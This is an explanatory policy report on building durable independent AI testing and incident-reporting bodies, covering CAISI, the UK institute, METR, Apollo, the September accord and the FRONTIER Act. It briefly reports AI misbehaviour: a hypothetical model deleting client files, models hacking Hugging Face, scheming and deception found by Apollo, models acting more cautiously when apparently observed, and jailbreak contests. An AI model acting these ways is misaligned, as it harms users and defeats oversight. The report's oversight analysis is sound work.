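# Independent testing and incident reporting for AI: how to build institutions that last for decades

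## What is an independent testing system for AI, and what would it mean for one to last?

Independent testing of artificial intelligence means that people who do not work for an AI company examine the company and its models. Most attention goes to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A tester might test whether a new model can help someone break into a hospital's network, or whether thieves could copy the model from the company's servers. The tester then reports to people who have a decision to make, such as a regulator or a customer.

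Independent checks are routine for food, aircraft and company accounts, but in AI they are new and mostly voluntary. In early December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledge adds a hiring deadline to a September accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as self-regulation. A company could honor such a pledge at first and drop it months later.

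### Why a developer's own word is not enough

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. That would make it an excellent judge of whether the model is safe, except that it earns money when the model looks safe enough to sell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

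*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problem. It describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their checks, or to sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. It also describes groupthink, which can occur without bad faith. Careful developers are also at a disadvantage in the market as long as buyers cannot tell them from careless ones, who can make the same safety claims while spending less.

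It would help if developers published more, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole answer, because some of the relevant facts should stay secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model might assist a weapons program could help people who want to build weapons. Other facts mean little without an expert to interpret them. The idea is therefore to have a tester who sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

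Developers accept part of this case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add expertise and independent methods. But it described developers engaging assessors "where appropriate", with timing and depth suited to each case. Most of the disagreement is about who decides whether, when and how deeply to assess a model. There is some evidence that outside assessors find flaws. Brundage and colleagues report that a British and an American government body found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

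### The parts of a testing system

An independent testing system for AI needs a tester, someone to decide what counts as a pass, someone to check the tester, and someone to collect reports when an approved model goes wrong. This section follows an imaginary company's model, Heron, through the system to show how these parts fit together.

Before a company builds Heron, an AI model, a standard-setter specifies which dangers a tester must look for and how strong the evidence must be. The company then picks an outside tester and pays for the testing, an arrangement called developer-pays. The tester gets access to Heron with its safeguards switched off, to internal records, and to staff. It gives Heron a series of hacking tasks and counts how many the model completes. It also compares the company's written safety policy with what employees do, and finds that the company monitors its customers'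 use of Heron but not its own employees' use. The company then starts monitoring employees' use too. Its board and the regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a summary that leaves out confidential details.

A hospital chain then uses the result to decide whether to buy, an insurer uses it to set a price, and a regulator uses it to decide whether to ask further questions. Some months later, the overseer of testers reviews the file on Heron to check whether the tester did the work properly. If not, the tester may lose its right to practice.

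Later, while working unattended for an accounting firm, Heron permanently deletes client files. Its developer sends an incident report, a record of harm or a near miss, to the body that collects them. That body already has two similar reports about other companies' models, which no single developer could have known. It tells the standard-setter about the pattern, and the standard-setter adds a test that Heron's successor must take. Without a body to collect the reports, each of the three companies would have dismissed its own incident as a fluke.

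Proposals assign these roles differently. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several, including a single testing body, government approval before release, testers who work inside the companies, and a market of private assessors. Recent US laws and bills often call a private assessor that a government licenses or designates an independent verification organization, or IVO. Brundage and colleagues favor private testers under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology, and that a purely private system would decline into testing for show. They also prefer not to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution.

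### Four words that are easy to confuse

Testers carry out evaluations and audits on developers. Higher bodies grant accreditation and licences to testers.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, as in the example of Heron and the break-in tasks. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system or of the organization behind it. An audit checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard, using non-public information. Only an audit could have revealed the lack of employee monitoring, since questioning the model would not have uncovered it.

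Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a tester is competent and impartial. A licence is a government's permission to act as a tester, which the government can suspend or withdraw. A tester might hold either without the other. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a report from the US government agency NTIA, points out that strict credentials can shrink an already small supply of testers. Neither accreditation nor a licence guarantees a good test, because an honest and competent tester can still apply a useless standard.

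There may currently be no standard for auditors to apply. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field had not settled what a rigorous AI audit involves. So even when a company truthfully announces that it has hired an auditor, readers learn little from the announcement.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, offers a usable minimum standard for calling a tester "independent". Developers should not own or govern the tester or do other significant business with it, no payment should depend on what the tester finds, and the tester should have full editorial control over what it writes.

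### What it means to last

Durability here means that a testing system keeps doing its job through changes of government, funder, industry and technology. A system can exist without achieving much. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Much of an institution's work can also continue after it is abolished, as when the US Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new board.

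Several things can break a testing system:

- A new government can close a public tester or starve it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, lost its existence in 1995 after control of Congress changed hands.
- A funder can leave. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable", and warns that small organizations easily come to depend on the companies they assess.
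- The tester can come to serve the developer, which is known as capture. Money is the obvious route, but there is a friendlier one. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, described to Krywko what happens to auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks: the people they should criticize become almost their friends.
- Tests can go stale. The research lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, with more cautious answers for employees of AI labs. The effect was small on average. Older models sometimes gave it away in their written reasoning, though, and newer ones no longer do.
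- Skilled staff can leave, often for the developers, where much of the talent already works. Chiodo's view is that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which makes each departure expensive.
- Developers can withdraw access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user, and that the rest depend on the companies' goodwill.

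One of these failures can lead to another. A tester that loses its funder may turn to a developer for money, and one that loses its best people may keep running last year's tests because nobody is left to write new ones.

It makes sense to plan a testing institution over decades because the legal powers and trust it needs build up much more slowly than models change. A model can be obsolete within a year, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can mislead within days or weeks. By contrast, the United States made approval of drugs before sale compulsory after a poisoning disaster in 1937, but didn't require evidence that a drug works until after the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–61. Trust also builds slowly, and one scandal can damage it across a whole industry for years.

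Incident records are probably the clearest example of why a testing system should last. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious kind of failure happens at random about once in ten years. The chance that the records contain no example of it is 61% after five years and 5% after thirty. Old incidents with retired models will lose some of their relevance, but mistakes such as failing to pass a warning on to management can happen with any model.

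Evidence on government agencies suggests that thirty-year planning matters even if AI could transform the world within a few years, because the danger to an institution comes early. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of closure rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work, and then declines. They argue that politicians wait to see how an agency turns out before they act, and that recreating the same agency after closure is practically impossible. A testing body that opens in 2027 would reach the peak risk in 2032, with a US presidential election in between.

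### The arithmetic of survival

Small yearly risks of closing add up over decades. If a body has the same chance *p* of closing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A body with a 3% chance of closing each year has about a 40% chance of surviving thirty years (0.97³⁰), while one with a 1% chance of closing each year has about a 74% chance. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts for any real body.

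An annual closure rate of 3% is, if anything, slightly optimistic, at least for an American public body. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 US federal agencies and counted 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8% a year. (The article gives the share that closed as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.) Private testers may do better or worse.

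| Illustrative case | Still open after 10 years | Still open after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One body, 3.8% a year | 68% | 31% |
| One body, 3% a year | 74% | 40% |
| One body, 1.5% a year | 86% | 64% |
| One body, 1% a year | 90% | 74% |
| At least one of two unconnected bodies, 3% a year each | 93% | 64% |

Over thirty years, halving the risk that one body closes does about as much good as founding a second, unconnected one. Halving that risk may be possible, since Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

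The model is crude in two ways. It assumes a constant risk of closure, but the real risk varies with age, as the peak at five years shows. It also counts closures rather than whether the work continues, so it underestimates survival when work moves to a new home and overestimates it when a body stays open but achieves nothing.

The bigger problem is that the last row assumes the two bodies are unconnected. The 64% comes from multiplying their chances of failure (60% times 60% is 36%) and subtracting the result from 100%, which is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office at its founding. When control of the whole government switched from one party to the other, the increase was 236%, enough to turn 3% a year into about 10%. A single election can therefore raise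 the risk for every body founded under the same party at once.

Elections are only one such link. Two testers may share a funder, or rely on the same test and find that it stops working for both in the same month. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a single decision in California can end access for testers on different continents.

Suppose each of the two bodies still has a 3% chance of closing each year, but 2 of those 3 percentage points come from events that would close both. The chance that at least one survives thirty years drops from 64% to about 51%. If every threat is shared, it drops to 40%, the same as for a single body.

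## Who tests AI systems from outside today, and what does their position rest on?

Two government institutes and a few private organizations do most of the outside testing of frontier models in late 2026. No law requires either institute to exist, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model. The private testers depend on donations or contracts, including some contracts with the companies they test. At most of these organizations, a single decision by one person or company could end the work.

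### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It did some of its first pre-release testing jointly with its British counterpart.

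Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute continued without the order, but its first director left within weeks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and redirected it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as AI's help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and act as the industry's main contact in government. A few months later it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in both performance and security.

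Lutnick didn't need a vote in Congress for any of this. The institute is still open and still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but a new government quickly changed its purpose and could have closed it about as easily.

In May 2026, CAISI added pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. These agreements are voluntary, so they last only as long as both sides want them to.

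Congress could make the center's position more secure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on CAISI near the front. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reuses the title of a 2024 bill that would have written the original institute into law. Neither has passed, so the center still lacks the protection that Lewis found in a statute.

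### The June order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that revived part of a policy he had abolished seventeen months earlier. PPC Land (2026) says both policies rest on the same idea, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. The new order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

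A draft that Politico published on May 22 set the vetting period at 90 days instead of 30, and Trump was due to sign that version in late May. According to PPC Land, he postponed the signing after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The 30 days may be a maximum, since Newsday (2026) describes the vetting as lasting "up to a month". If so, a developer that handed over its model a week before launch could plausibly say that it had taken part.

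The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework setting out the details. On August 4 they went through a draft in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check which models qualify for review or what the reviewers look for. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

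On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but they wanted the standards, structure and operating details made public, partly because a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage.

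Withholding all of it is hard to justify. A detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone who wants a weapon, but officials could publish a list of who tests what, and for how long, without that risk. Secrecy also makes the arrangement easier to drop. If officials stopped testing for one kind of danger next year, outsiders would have no published standard to hold them to.

By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement for new models, but in practice the government has other leverage. Forlini reports that export controls in June kept two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had worked with the government on their security. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model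 know that the government has another way to delay its release, which probably makes access more dependable than goodwill alone would, at least under an administration that cares about it. A successor could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

### What the September accord asks of auditors

The June order covers testing by the government. The closest thing to a federal policy on private auditors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, named for the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills one page, and the signatures are on another. Trump signed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although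 it has an agreement with CAISI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that asks for four layers of checks. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should then receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

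Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the signed text, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. If a company plans to scan a thousandth of its model's conversations for signs of hacking, and does exactly that, its auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. A reader might take this to mean that the company catches hackers.

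Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could examine controls it helped design, and two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. These gaps are real, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that favored accredited firms.

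The timetable from December fills few of these gaps. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31 but need not have minimum standards for their internal controls until January 31, 2027. So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor will check, and it sets those standards itself. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer standards to check against. They will also "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January.

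Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord against companies that ignore it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. Five days later, though, he put the commission's chairman near the top of the task force that follows up on the accord (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The commission could in principle treat a broken public pledge as deception, but it would have to be willing to confront companies the president has just praised.

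The signatories disagree about where the accord leads. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Sacks, who treated the work as finished. Trump still opposes federal legislation. For now, a signatory that dismisses its auditor risks little beyond embarrassment.

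### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is older than the American one and has more money. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, looks for ways around their safeguards, and pays for outside research. It also wrote Inspect, a free software toolkit for running evaluations that other testers would still have if the institute closed.

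The institute has already survived one change of government. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological weapons. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

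The British change came four months before Lutnick renamed the American body, and both changes removed the word "safety". The motives probably differed. The British institute kept a broad research program, including work on whether people could lose control of AI systems. But in each case a single minister redefined the institution without legislation.

The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, roughly eight times what Congress first allowed its American counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gets its money through it. Kyle said in November 2024 that the government would make the institute a separate body established by law. No such law has followed, so a tight spending review or a reorganization of the department could still end its work.

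Like CAISI, the institute depends on developers for access. Microsoft signed testing agreements with both on the same day, and the Superintelligence newsletter describes the British agreement as deliberately broader. But most frontier developers are American, so the British institute, unlike CAISI, is vulnerable to US export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. If the US government put another model under the kind of controls it used in June, British testers might need an exemption to examine it. Good relations between the two governments make that look unlikely now, but they may not last thirty years.

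### METR and the argument over its independence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It started as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organization at the end of 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Developers have given it early access to models and sometimes access to internal information. Donors fund its work. Its largest publicly known gift, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists brought together by the conference organization TED.

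In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated the incident from outside, though no federal law required OpenAI to give it access. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months earlier and that the company had ignored them. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

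The investigation soon drew attention to the people who carried it out. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing testing groups as too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for this closeness and for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has sent money and people into AI safety.

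One tie is that a lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another is that an Anthropic employee left the company to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

That reply deals well with the charge that OpenAI bought a friendly report, but less well with the suspicion that the people involved belong to one small circle. Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later became head of AI safety at the US institute that is now CAISI. On the facts that Curi reports, METR could meet all of the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independence, but a marriage would still concern people.

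AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do. They have a point, because a rule that barred anyone with a friend or a former job at a developer would leave very few competent testers. A narrower rule could have helped by requiring investigators to step aside from cases about a company that a spouse helps to govern. It would also have to cover a spouse's expected appointments, since the suspicion here comes from the timing.

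The complaint about effective altruism is harder to answer with a rule because it is about outlook. Even if METR published every donor and every method, an official who distrusts the movement might still prefer someone else. This matters more now that companies are choosing auditors under the accord, because they have an interest in picking one the White House will accept. METR would survive being passed over, since donors fund it, but it could not do much testing if the main developers stopped giving it more access than ordinary customers get.

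### Other private testers

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specializes in testing whether a model will hide its aims or sabotage its instructions when it has a reason to. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, after finding that the model schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published that advice and released a later version. The case is encouraging, but it depended on Anthropic, which had given Apollo the model and could have kept the result private. Apollo has been funded partly by grants and partly by paid contracts, so losing a few large clients would hurt Apollo in a way that it would not hurt METR.

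Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University started Gray Swan in 2024. The company sells security testing and protective software for AI, and it runs public contests in which people compete to make models break their rules. In one contest, held with the UK institute in 2025, entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Paying customers make Gray Swan less dependent on philanthropy, but they also create conflicts of interest. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of the board's safety committee. This is a much closer tie to a developer than the ones critics object to at METR. Startups are often acquired, and if a developer bought Gray Swan, it would no longer be independent.

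Larger and more conventional firms also want the work. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes. Desai describes a new joint product from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Such firms have long experience checking evidence and handling conflicts of interest but much less experience with frontier models, and Desai concedes that neither kind of expertise qualifies a firm to assess everything.

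Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. The labs would have the expertise, but Curi reports that some consider the idea unlikely because the labs are fierce competitors.

### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that argues for audits and studies how to do them well, but does not sell them. It has also proposed a way to accredit auditors. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until late 2024, launched it in January 2026 with about $7.5 million from donors. Its main publication so far is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a report by Brundage and colleagues. Because AVERI was founded to promote audits, its estimates of their benefits call for some caution. Its findings about how little access testers have are easier to trust, because testers elsewhere describe the same thing.

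AVERI depends the least of these bodies on developers' goodwill, because it can continue its research without testing anyone's model. It depends more on its donors, since a young institute with a few million dollars could close if its first backers did not renew their grants.

### What each body rests on

Two governments, several kinds of donor and a few commercial firms back these bodies, but their access depends on a narrower group. CAISI, the UK institute, METR and Apollo all need permission from largely the same developers, so a few chief executives acting together could stop the deepest testing at all four. Elections would threaten the two government institutes far more than the private testers. The table lists no statute as a basis for any of these bodies' positions.

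| Body | What its existence rests on | Income | What its access rests on | Event that could end its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Executive decision | Federal budget | Voluntary agreements, with the June 2026 executive order behind them | The commerce secretary closes or redirects it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Department's budget, £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements | A spending review or reorganization cuts it |
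| METR | Donations | Donations, none from frontier developers | Developers' goodwill | The main developers withdraw access |
| Apollo Research | Contracts and donations | Paid work and grants | Contracts and goodwill | Its largest clients leave |
| Gray Swan | Contracts | Customers and investors | Contracts and publicly available models | A developer buys it |
| AVERI | Donations | Donations | Needs little, since it studies audits | Its first donors do not renew |
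| Auditors under the September accord | A voluntary pledge, then a contract | The company under audit | The contract | The company lets the contract lapse |

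## What do the new laws and bills require of private testers?

No statute backs the work of METR, Apollo and most other private testers. American legislators began to change that in 2026. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to bring in an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California will set standards for testers and keep a register of them, but developers there don't have to use one. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go well beyond either state, and Anthropic has circulated a looser alternative.

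### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments that regulate AI run into one of two problems. If officials write detailed rules themselves, they face a technical deficit, because statutes and court rulings take a long time to produce and are hard to turn into requirements that an engineer can apply to a model. If they leave the details to industry standards bodies, as most governments have, they create a democratic deficit, because an unelected committee then decides how much danger to accept in exchange for how much benefit, which is a question of values.

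Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. They propose that government choose the goal and private companies work out how to reach it. For example, a government might cap the share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI approves. It would license private regulators that showed they could keep banks under the cap, and audit them afterwards. Every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Competition would push the regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.

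Judging private regulators by outcomes works best when officials can count those outcomes. Fraud happens every day, so officials could soon spot a bad regulator from the figures. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose that the developers under a careful regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a careless one have a 2% chance. The careful regulator would have about a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe and the careless one about a 90% chance, so an official who looked only at outcomes could hardly tell them apart.

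A government that licenses testers of frontier models therefore has to judge their methods in advance. That requires technical skill inside government, which Hadfield and Clark hoped regulatory markets would make less necessary. They do not expect these markets to suit every problem, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would put much of this idea into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that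 overrides state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were a reason to support the FRONTIER Act.

The duties grow with the size of the company:

| Category in the bill | Threshold | Outside testing it must buy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
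| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The dollar figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill has tiers because "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

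The dollar thresholds are fair to small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company enters a category only if it exceeds both thresholds. A lab that had spent $12 billion on AI but had hardly begun to sell anything would be exempt from the yearly audit and the licensed IVO requirement, even if its model were the most capable in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents.

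### Compliance audits and licensed assessments

The bill would require every large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor would check each year whether the company has "substantially complied" with it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the September accord leaves each company to decide what its controls are for. The auditor would have to demonstrate competence but wouldn't need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the company would be allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the result.

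An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It could object to a control that works as the company intended but is too weak to stop a thief. Its work also covers models the company uses only internally, which matters because a developer can run a dangerous model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

IVOs apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behavior, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

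This definition brings back the democratic deficit. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one expects it to speed up medical research and the other doubts it. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make choices like this, which weigh possible cures against possible deaths. The Commerce Department could narrow the disagreement by regulation, but the bill does not require it to specify how to weigh the two.

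A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will prescribe fixes and keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. That may be difficult to do honestly, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

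The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Gray Swan would probably struggle to do this while one of its founders chairs OpenAI's safety committee. METR is better placed, but the bill also calls for rules on the independence of an IVO's personnel and leadership, which could bring the personal ties of METR's staff into question again. Developers hire licensed IVOs, so even an applicant that starts out independent comes to depend on the industry for its income.

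### From a report to a remedy

An IVO could set its own reporting schedule, as long as it reported at least once every six months. It would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a harsh report while disputing the wording.

Suppose an IVO delivers a report on the imaginary model Heron on March 1 and recommends tighter monitoring. Heron's developer has until March 15 to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendation. The IVO then has seven days, until March 22 at the latest, to say whether it considers that adequate. By March 31 the developer must send the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO learns in May that its conclusion no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplementary report, and the developer's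 final response is due within 21 days of receiving it. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses these deadlines faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer that files everything on time but leaves the problem unfixed appears to face no such penalty. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some fixes compulsory, and publication would at least reveal a refusal to fix the problem, unless the developer could justify redacting it. Still, an IVO has much less power than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagine, which could write their own requirements and punish companies that broke them.

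The exception is when an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. But the Secretary does not have to act on a referral, and the 72 hours begin only once the IVO has made its determination, so an IVO that wanted to avoid a confrontation could keep investigating its suspicions for weeks.

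### Immunity, licence loss and a yearly check on the market

It would be very hard to sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe. The bill allows claims only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. People who lost only property would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and they couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed.

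Some immunity makes sense because a nonprofit the size of METR could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and probably could not insure against one, so few competent testers might apply without it. But shielding deliberate liars from property claims does little for honest testers, and Congress could probably remove that protection without deterring good applicants.

Since IVOs face little threat from lawsuits, the main risk for a careless one is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence, or has verified a model that turns out to have inadequate protections. In the last case, the IVO can defend itself by showing that it identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report flaws, but also a reason to protect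 themselves by recording every conceivable doubt, which would make the important recommendations hard to find.

Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed IVOs, estimate whether they can meet demand, look at what keeps new ones out, judge how independent they are from the AI industry, and recommend changes. Because the office works for Congress, the commerce secretary could not cancel an embarrassing report.

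The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence. If Congress enacted it on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due by the end of August. If the Under Secretary then issued the first licence in December 2027, existing very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might not arrive until mid-2029. If the Under Secretary never issued a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin, so an administration that disliked the law could keep its central part from taking effect without a repeal.

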